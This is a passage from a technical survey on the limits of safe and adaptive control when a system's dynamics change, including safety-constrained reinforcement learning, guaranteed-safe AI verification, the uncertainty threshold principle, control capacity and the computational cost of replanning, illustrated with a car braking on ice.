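Both models are probabilistic, so each prediction is a set of sampled paths. The controller heavily penalises a plan if the probability of leaving the safe region exceeds a permitted limit under either model. Chen and colleagues set this limit to zero.

CASRL was tested on a cart that must swing a pole upright without exceeding an angle limit, and on a robot arm that must bring medicine to a moving patient's mouth without touching the patient. The pole's length and the masses varied from a third to five thirds of their values in the prior model. CASRL violated its constraints less often and earned more reward than the meta-learning method of Nagabandi and colleagues.

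Removing the constraint from the prior model significantly increased violations, especially early in training, but hardly changed the reward. Without pre-training in simulation, the system learned much less well. Another component ensured that the learned model trained on the rare unsafe transitions. When it was removed, predictions became less accurate in the unsafe region but stayed as accurate in the safe region. This component is a practical answer to objective mismatch because it improves the model where a constraint depends on it.

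Chen and colleagues did not test the constraints without adaptation, so their results do not separate the effects of the two on safety. The environment also changed only between episodes. If a road froze during a drive and the prior model described dry tarmac, the fixed constraint would offer little protection, because it would allow the same late braking as the outdated learned model. The constraint guards mainly against errors that adaptation introduces. Guarding against ice would require a prior model with weak brakes, which would be a worst-case design.

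A safety check trained on a faulty model's predictions can fail along with the model. In Cao and Bansal's slippery-zone test, one safety estimate was trained on the world model's predictions. As the car sped up, this estimate indicated that the path was becoming safer, so the filter did not widen its margin.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to prove that an AI system is safe before anyone uses it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a family of such approaches with three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states what must not happen, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that, according to the model, the system meets the specification. The world model should cover every future effect that is relevant to the specification, but it does not have to be complete. Where feasible,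 it should err on the side of caution by including more outcomes than can really occur.

One objection is that such a model goes out of date. A proof that the car stops 1 m before the wall assumes that the brakes provide 6 m/s². After the road freezes, the proof is still valid, but its assumption no longer describes the car. The proposal's call for caution partly answers this. If the model allows any deceleration from 3 to 6 m/s², the guarantee still holds on the ice, but it has the same drawbacks and limits as any worst-case design.

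The alternative is to keep updating both the model and the proof. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for models that keep learning but can still be formally analysed, so that an agent can detect and correct departures from its specification. This is a research programme, not yet a tested system. For a car on ice, it would also add work that must finish before the last safe moment, because the verifier would have to check the updated model while the car travelled 12 m every second.

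## How fast can the world change before control is impossible?

Engineers can replace a slow estimator or verifier with a faster one, but some changes are impossible for any controller to handle, even one that uses all the information in its data and computes instantly. Control theorists have worked out the exact limit for a few simple systems.

### The uncertainty threshold principle

Let $x_t$ be a drone's deviation from its hovering point at step $t$, and $u_t$ the correction that the controller applies:

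$$x_{t+1} = a_t x_t + b_t u_t + \text{noise}$$

The factor $a_t$ determines how much a deviation grows in one step without correction, and $b_t$ is the strength of the correction. In *The uncertainty threshold principle*, Athans, Ku and Gershwin (1977) studied control when these parameters are uncertain. In their example, $a_t$ and $b_t$ take new random values at every step, independent of all earlier ones. The controller knows their averages and variances but must choose $u_t$ without knowing their current values.

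Ku, Athans and Varaiya (1977), in *The Effects of Discounted Cost on the Uncertainty Threshold Principle*, give a short derivation of the limit. With a correction $u_t = -k x_t$, and leaving out the noise, the mean square of the deviation changes in one step by the factor

$$E[(a - kb)^2] = E[a^2] - 2k\,E[ab] + k^2 E[b^2]$$

The best choice is $k = E[ab]/E[b^2]$, which leaves

$$m = E[a^2] - \frac{(E[ab])^2}{E[b^2]}$$

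No controller can achieve a smaller factor, because past values contain no information about the next ones. If $m$ is below 1, the mean square stays bounded. Otherwise it grows without limit, and no optimal control exists for an infinite horizon. A controller can still minimise the cost over a finite horizon, but when $m$ is above 1 that cost rises exponentially with the horizon.

When only $a$ varies, $m$ is simply the variance of $a$. Its average does not matter, because the controller can cancel any growth that it can predict. When only $b$ varies, with mean $\bar b$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the threshold parameter is

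$$m = a^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\bar b^2 + \sigma^2}$$

If deviations double at every step, $\sigma$ must be below 58% of the mean. If they grow by 10% per step, $\sigma$ can be up to 218% of the mean. If they shrink by themselves, $m$ is always below 1. *Stochastic Control with Affine Dynamics and Extended Quadratic Costs* (2018) computed the costs numerically with $a$, $b$ or both random, and the costs diverged as the principle predicts.

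When future costs are discounted, an optimal policy can leave the system unstable. Many reinforcement learning methods multiply a cost $k$ steps in the future by $\alpha^k$, where $\alpha$ is slightly below 1. Ku and colleagues prove that an optimal policy then exists whenever $m$ is below $1/\alpha$, but if $m$ is also above 1, the system is unstable under that policy. With $\alpha = 0.99$ and $m = 1.005$, the mean square deviation grows more than 140-fold over 1,000 steps, although the total discounted cost is finite.

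### Switching that the controller cannot see

Most real changes last longer than one step. Guo, in *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, a survey from 2002, includes a system whose growth factor switches between two values, $A_1$ and $A_2$, with probability $p$ at each step. The controller never observes the current value directly. It can keep the mean square deviation bounded if and only if

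$$(A_2 - A_1)^2\, p(1-p) < 1$$

This is the uncertainty threshold again, with $b = 1$. The controller can infer from a large movement which factor was active at the last step, but not whether a switch has happened since. The left-hand side is the variance that remains given the previous factor.

Suppose the factors are 0.5 and 3.5, a gap of 3, and the probability $p$ of switching between them is 0.3. After a step with factor 0.5, the expected next factor is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 3.5 = 1.4, so the controller cancels growth of 1.4. The remaining factor is −0.9 with probability 0.7 and 2.1 with probability 0.3, so the mean square of the deviation grows by a factor of 1.89. With $p = 0.1$, the same calculation gives 0.81, so the deviation shrinks on average. For a gap of 3, control is possible only if $p$ is below about 0.127 or above about 0.873.

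| Chance of a switch at each step | Average steps between switches | Largest gap the controller can handle |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 10.05 |
| 10% | 10 | 3.33 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 3.33 |
| 99% | 1.01 | 10.05 |

The obstacle is therefore unpredictability. A system that switches at almost every step is as easy to control as one that hardly ever switches, because in both cases the controller can guess the next factor. With two modes, the hardest case is a 50% chance of switching at each step, which Tomashevskiy's traffic simulation used. Updating the model faster would not help here, since even an ideal controller that knows the previous factor exactly cannot do better without some sign of the switch before it happens.

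### Control capacity

Whether control is impossible also depends on what the controller has to guarantee. A bounded mean square is a fairly strict requirement, because rare but enormous deviations can break it even if the system usually behaves well. Ranade and Sahai (2017), in *Control Capacity*, treat the whole range of requirements together. Their system is

$$x_{t+1} = a\,(x_t + B_t u_t)$$

with a known growth factor $a$ and a random control effect $B_t$. They define the control capacity, the rate in bits per step at which a controller can reduce uncertainty about the state, as

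$$C_\eta = \max_d \; -\frac{1}{\eta}\log_2 E\left[\,|1 + B d|^\eta\,\right]$$

A controller can keep the average of $|x|^\eta$ bounded if $C_\eta$ is larger than $\log_2|a|$, but not if $C_\eta$ is smaller. Setting $\eta = 2$ gives the uncertainty threshold principle. Very large values of $\eta$ correspond to robust control, where a bound must hold with certainty. Values near zero correspond to the weakest useful kind of stability.

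Suppose the effect of a correction is equally likely to be anywhere between half and one and a half times its normal strength. The formula gives these limits:

| Requirement | Capacity | Fastest growth per step |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation stays within a fixed bound with certainty | 1.00 bit | 2.0 times |
| Mean square deviation stays bounded | 1.85 bits | 3.6 times |
| Deviation rarely leaves some sufficiently wide range | 2.59 bits | 6.0 times |

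Beyond a factor of 6.0, the probability that the deviation exceeds any given limit tends to 1 whatever the controller does. Ruling out collisions requires something close to the top row, so control that is safe in this sense becomes impossible at a factor of 2.0.

Capacity also measures how much advance information helps. If a sensor showed before each step whether the control effect would be in the upper or lower half of its range, the last limit would rise from 6.0 to 10.9. That one bit of information adds about 0.86 bits of capacity. A perfect record of past control effects adds nothing, because past effects are independent of the next one.

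### Learning while the state grows

After an abrupt change, the new dynamics may stay constant, so past data do become informative. The controller then has to learn the dynamics before the deviation gets out of hand. Guo's survey gives an exact limit for the system

$$y_{t+1} = f(y_t) + u_t + w_{t+1}$$

where the noise $w$ is bounded and the controller knows nothing about $f$ except a limit $L$ on its average slope over long distances. One controller can stabilise every such system if and only if $L < \tfrac32 + \sqrt2$, or about 2.91.

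The controller that achieves this limit predicts $f(y_t)$ from the nearest state it has visited before. If that state is a distance $d$ away, the prediction can be wrong by $Ld$. The controller therefore aims for the middle of the range of states visited so far, which leaves the most room for an error in either direction. Let $R_t$ be the width of that range. If each new state falls outside the old range, then $d = R_t - R_{t-1}$, and in the worst case the next state lands $Ld - R_t/2$ beyond the edge. Ignoring noise, this gives

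$$R_{t+1} = \left(L + \tfrac12\right) R_t - L R_{t-1}$$

The range can keep growing only if $z^2 - (L+\tfrac12)z + L = 0$ has a real solution above 1, which requires $L \ge \tfrac32 + \sqrt2$. For smaller $L$, the excursions eventually stop.

The range of states may become large before it stops growing. If the first two states are 1 m apart, the recurrence lets the range grow to 5.6 m for $L = 2$, to 42 m for $L = 2.5$ and to about 6,700 m for $L = 2.8$. A drone that is stable by this definition could hit a wall long before it settles, so the limit for safe control is well below the limit for stability. If the next state depends on the last two states instead of one, stabilisation becomes impossible at a slope of about 1.80. At the time of the survey, no one had shown whether it is always possible below that slope.

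Another of Guo's results shows that a model can converge to the truth while control fails. Here the controller knows the form of the dynamics but not the coefficient $\theta$:

$$y_{t+1} = \theta\, y_t^{\,b} + u_t + w_{t+1}$$

With Gaussian noise, a controller based on least squares stabilises the system for every exponent $b$ below 4. When $b$ is 4 or more, every controller has a positive probability of losing control, in which case the state grows faster than exponentially. The estimate of $\theta$ still converges to the true value, but the growing state multiplies the remaining error faster than new data reduce it. Without noise, control would be easy for any $b$.

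A rough calculation shows where the number 4 comes from. The most informative past measurement determines $\theta$ to within about $1/y_{t-1}^b$, so the next state is about $(y_t/y_{t-1})^b$. If $\ell_t$ is the logarithm of $y_t$, then $\ell_{t+1} = b(\ell_t - \ell_{t-1})$, and $\ell_t$ can grow forever only if $b \ge 4$.

In *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent* (September 2026), Liu found how the limit changes when the controller does not know $b$ either. One measurement cannot distinguish a large coefficient from a large exponent, so the controller needs measurements at two different state sizes and has to rely on older, less precise data. The recurrence becomes approximately $\ell_{t+1} = b(\ell_t - \ell_{t-2})$, and the critical exponent drops from 4 to $3\sqrt3/2$, or about 2.60.

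But the limit is still 4 if the exponent belongs to a known finite list. A controller can stabilise the system if the exponent is known to be either 3.00 or 3.01, but not if it may lie anywhere between them. For this system, a library of separate models is easier to learn from than a continuous range, however narrow.

The size of a library also sets a minimum for the time it takes to find the right model. Raginsky (2010), in *Divergence-Based Characterization of Fundamental Limitations of Adaptive Dynamical Systems*, proves a bound that holds for every controller and every identification method. If there are $N$ candidate models and the method must pick the right one with probability $q$, whichever it is, the measurements have to supply at least

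$$q \ln N - \ln 2$$

units of information in total. In the earlier example of change detection, light braking supplied 0.5 units per measurement. At that rate, finding the right one of 10,000 candidates 95% of the time takes at least 17 measurements, and finding the right one of a million takes at least 25. A car that takes 100 measurements per second at 12 m/s travels 2 m and 3 m in those times. A larger library therefore costs little extra time in principle, but no algorithm can bring the minimum to zero.

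### Losses that no learner can avoid

Instability is the extreme case. A controller can also remain stable and keep losing performance because it never catches up. Minasyan, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Online Control of Unknown Time-Varying Dynamical Systems*, prove a lower bound on this loss for linear systems

$$x_{t+1} = A_t x_t + B_t u_t + w_t$$

in which the matrices change and the controller observes only the states and costs. They measure regret, the extra cost compared with the best policy of a given class chosen in hindsight. If $\sigma^2$ measures how far the system's response varies around its average, then for some changing systems every algorithm has a regret over $T$ steps of at least

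$$C\,T\,\sigma$$

where $C$ is a fixed positive constant. The average loss per step therefore never falls to zero, however long the controller learns. The upper bound of Iten and colleagues leaves room for the same outcome under constant wear, but only a lower bound proves that better algorithms cannot avoid it.

The proof of the bound uses very simple systems. $A_t$ is always zero, so no deviation lasts more than one step, and the cost function never changes. Only $B_t$ varies, taking an independent random value at each step. The policies in the comparison class respond to past disturbances $w_t$. A controller can calculate each disturbance by subtracting the effect of its own action from the observed state, but only if it knows $B_t$.

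Gradu, Hazan and Minasyan (2022), in *Adaptive Regret for Control of Time-Varying Dynamics*, studied the same kind of system, except that the controller receives the true matrices after each action. The average loss per step then tends to zero, even when measured against the best policy for each separate stretch of time. The one-step delay is acceptable because the system must be stable or have a known stabilising controller. In this setting, uncertainty about past changes causes the persistent loss, and an accurate model would remove it, as the bottleneck claim predicts.

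Minasyan and colleagues also give an algorithm whose loss matches the term $T\sigma$, plus a term that grows as $T^{2/3}$. It learns the dynamics by applying random inputs during a fraction $T^{-1/3}$ of short time blocks, chosen at random. Over a million steps, that is one block in a hundred. The analysis includes the loss these tests add, but a random steering command near a wall could also cause an accident.

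### When replanning is the bottleneck

A controller with the right model still has to compute what to do. Minasyan and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find one fixed rule $u_t = K x_t$ whose total cost is within a small constant factor of the best possible, even if the controller knows all future dynamics and costs and there are no disturbances. This means that no method can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size, unless P = NP.

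Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, ask how much computation it takes to update an existing solution after a small change. Their setting has $S$ states, $A$ actions and a horizon of $H$ steps. The change is minimal, moving some probability from one next state to another for a single action in a single state. The algorithm knows exactly what changed and only has to maintain an approximate value of the total reward that the best policy can expect from the starting state.

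In the worst case, the average time needed per change over a long series of changes is almost proportional to $S \times A \times H$, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps. With a billion states, ten actions and 100 steps, that is roughly a trillion operations, which take 100 seconds on a processor that performs ten billion per second. Even distinguishing a best value above $H/4$ from one below $H/100$ takes this long. The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture that no algorithm for a standard logic problem is much faster than trying every possible answer.

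The proof turns a problem about sets into a planning problem. Some states represent sets and others represent their elements, and an agent that chooses a set moves to one of its elements. Only certain elements lead to a reward. When one element stops leading to a reward, the value of every set that contains it changes, and any of them may now be the best choice. If an algorithm could always find the new best value quickly, it could solve the set problem faster than the hypothesis allows.

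Updating the solution is much easier when the only change is a new action. The update time depends on the horizon and the required accuracy but does not grow with the number of states. A new action can only raise the best achievable values, whereas changed probabilities can repeatedly raise and lower them. Papadimitriou and Peng suggest that after other changes, solving the problem from scratch may be better than repairing the old solution.

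They also warn that a worst-case result never settles a question in deep learning. The hard examples need a carefully designed series of changes, and a model predictive controller does not need a value for every state, because it searches only a short way ahead from its current position. Still, planning can be the slower step in practice, as it was in the *AdaJEPA* experiments.

### How far the limits apply to real systems

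Several of these results assume that parameters take independent values at every step. Parikh (1979), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Optimal Linear Random Parameter Systems*, a master's thesis supervised by Athans, notes that this assumption makes learning impossible and is in some sense a worst case. Tyre wear and payload weight persist for many steps, and even ice usually covers a stretch of road, so a controller that measures often enough can learn about these changes while they still apply.

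Faster measurement also weakens the limits. In the switching example, splitting each step in two turns the growth factors of 0.5 and 3.5 into 0.71 and 1.87. The gap between them falls from 3 to 1.16, which a controller can handle at any switching probability. For a continuous system whose unknown dynamics grow at a rate of at most $L$ per second, Guo reports that control is possible if the time $h$ between measurements satisfies $Lh < \ln 4$, or about 1.39, and impossible if $Lh > 7.53$. The range between these values was still unresolved when the survey appeared. At 100 measurements per second, control is possible for growth rates up to about 139 per second, so the computer's sampling rate is unlikely to be the real limit in many machines.

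Brakes and motors often limit control because they respond with a delay, however often the sensors measure, and can apply only so much force. *Explicit Solution for Constrained Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Control with Multiplicative Noise* (2017) shows that once the control has limits, the uncertainty threshold no longer determines whether a solution exists. In its example, the threshold parameter is 0.40, far below 1, but the conditions for a solution also depend on several other parameters. A real system can therefore become uncontrollable well before the simple formula predicts.

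The exact numbers also come mostly from systems with a single state. Parikh found that extending the threshold principle to several states was analytically intractable. Later work generalised it, but there is no equally simple formula. Some limits may come from the mathematical description rather than the physical system. Liu applies the critical exponent to a body moving through a fluid damper, whose resistance rises with a power of the speed. A real damper only slows the body, but in the model the speed can grow without limit because the calculation holds the resistance constant for a whole time step. At high speed, this can reverse the body's direction and leave it moving faster than before.

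The car approaching the wall faces a different kind of limit, the distance at which it can detect the ice. This limit is the same whether the road froze a second ago or last week. Braking on ice is weak but not unstable, so the threshold principle does not prevent the car from stopping. Tomashevskiy compares predicted change with recovery capacity to try to estimate such a limit in advance from the system's own record. Driving more slowly makes the limit less restrictive because the car needs less distance to stop. On ice, it needs 6 m at 6 m/s and 24 m at 12 m/s.
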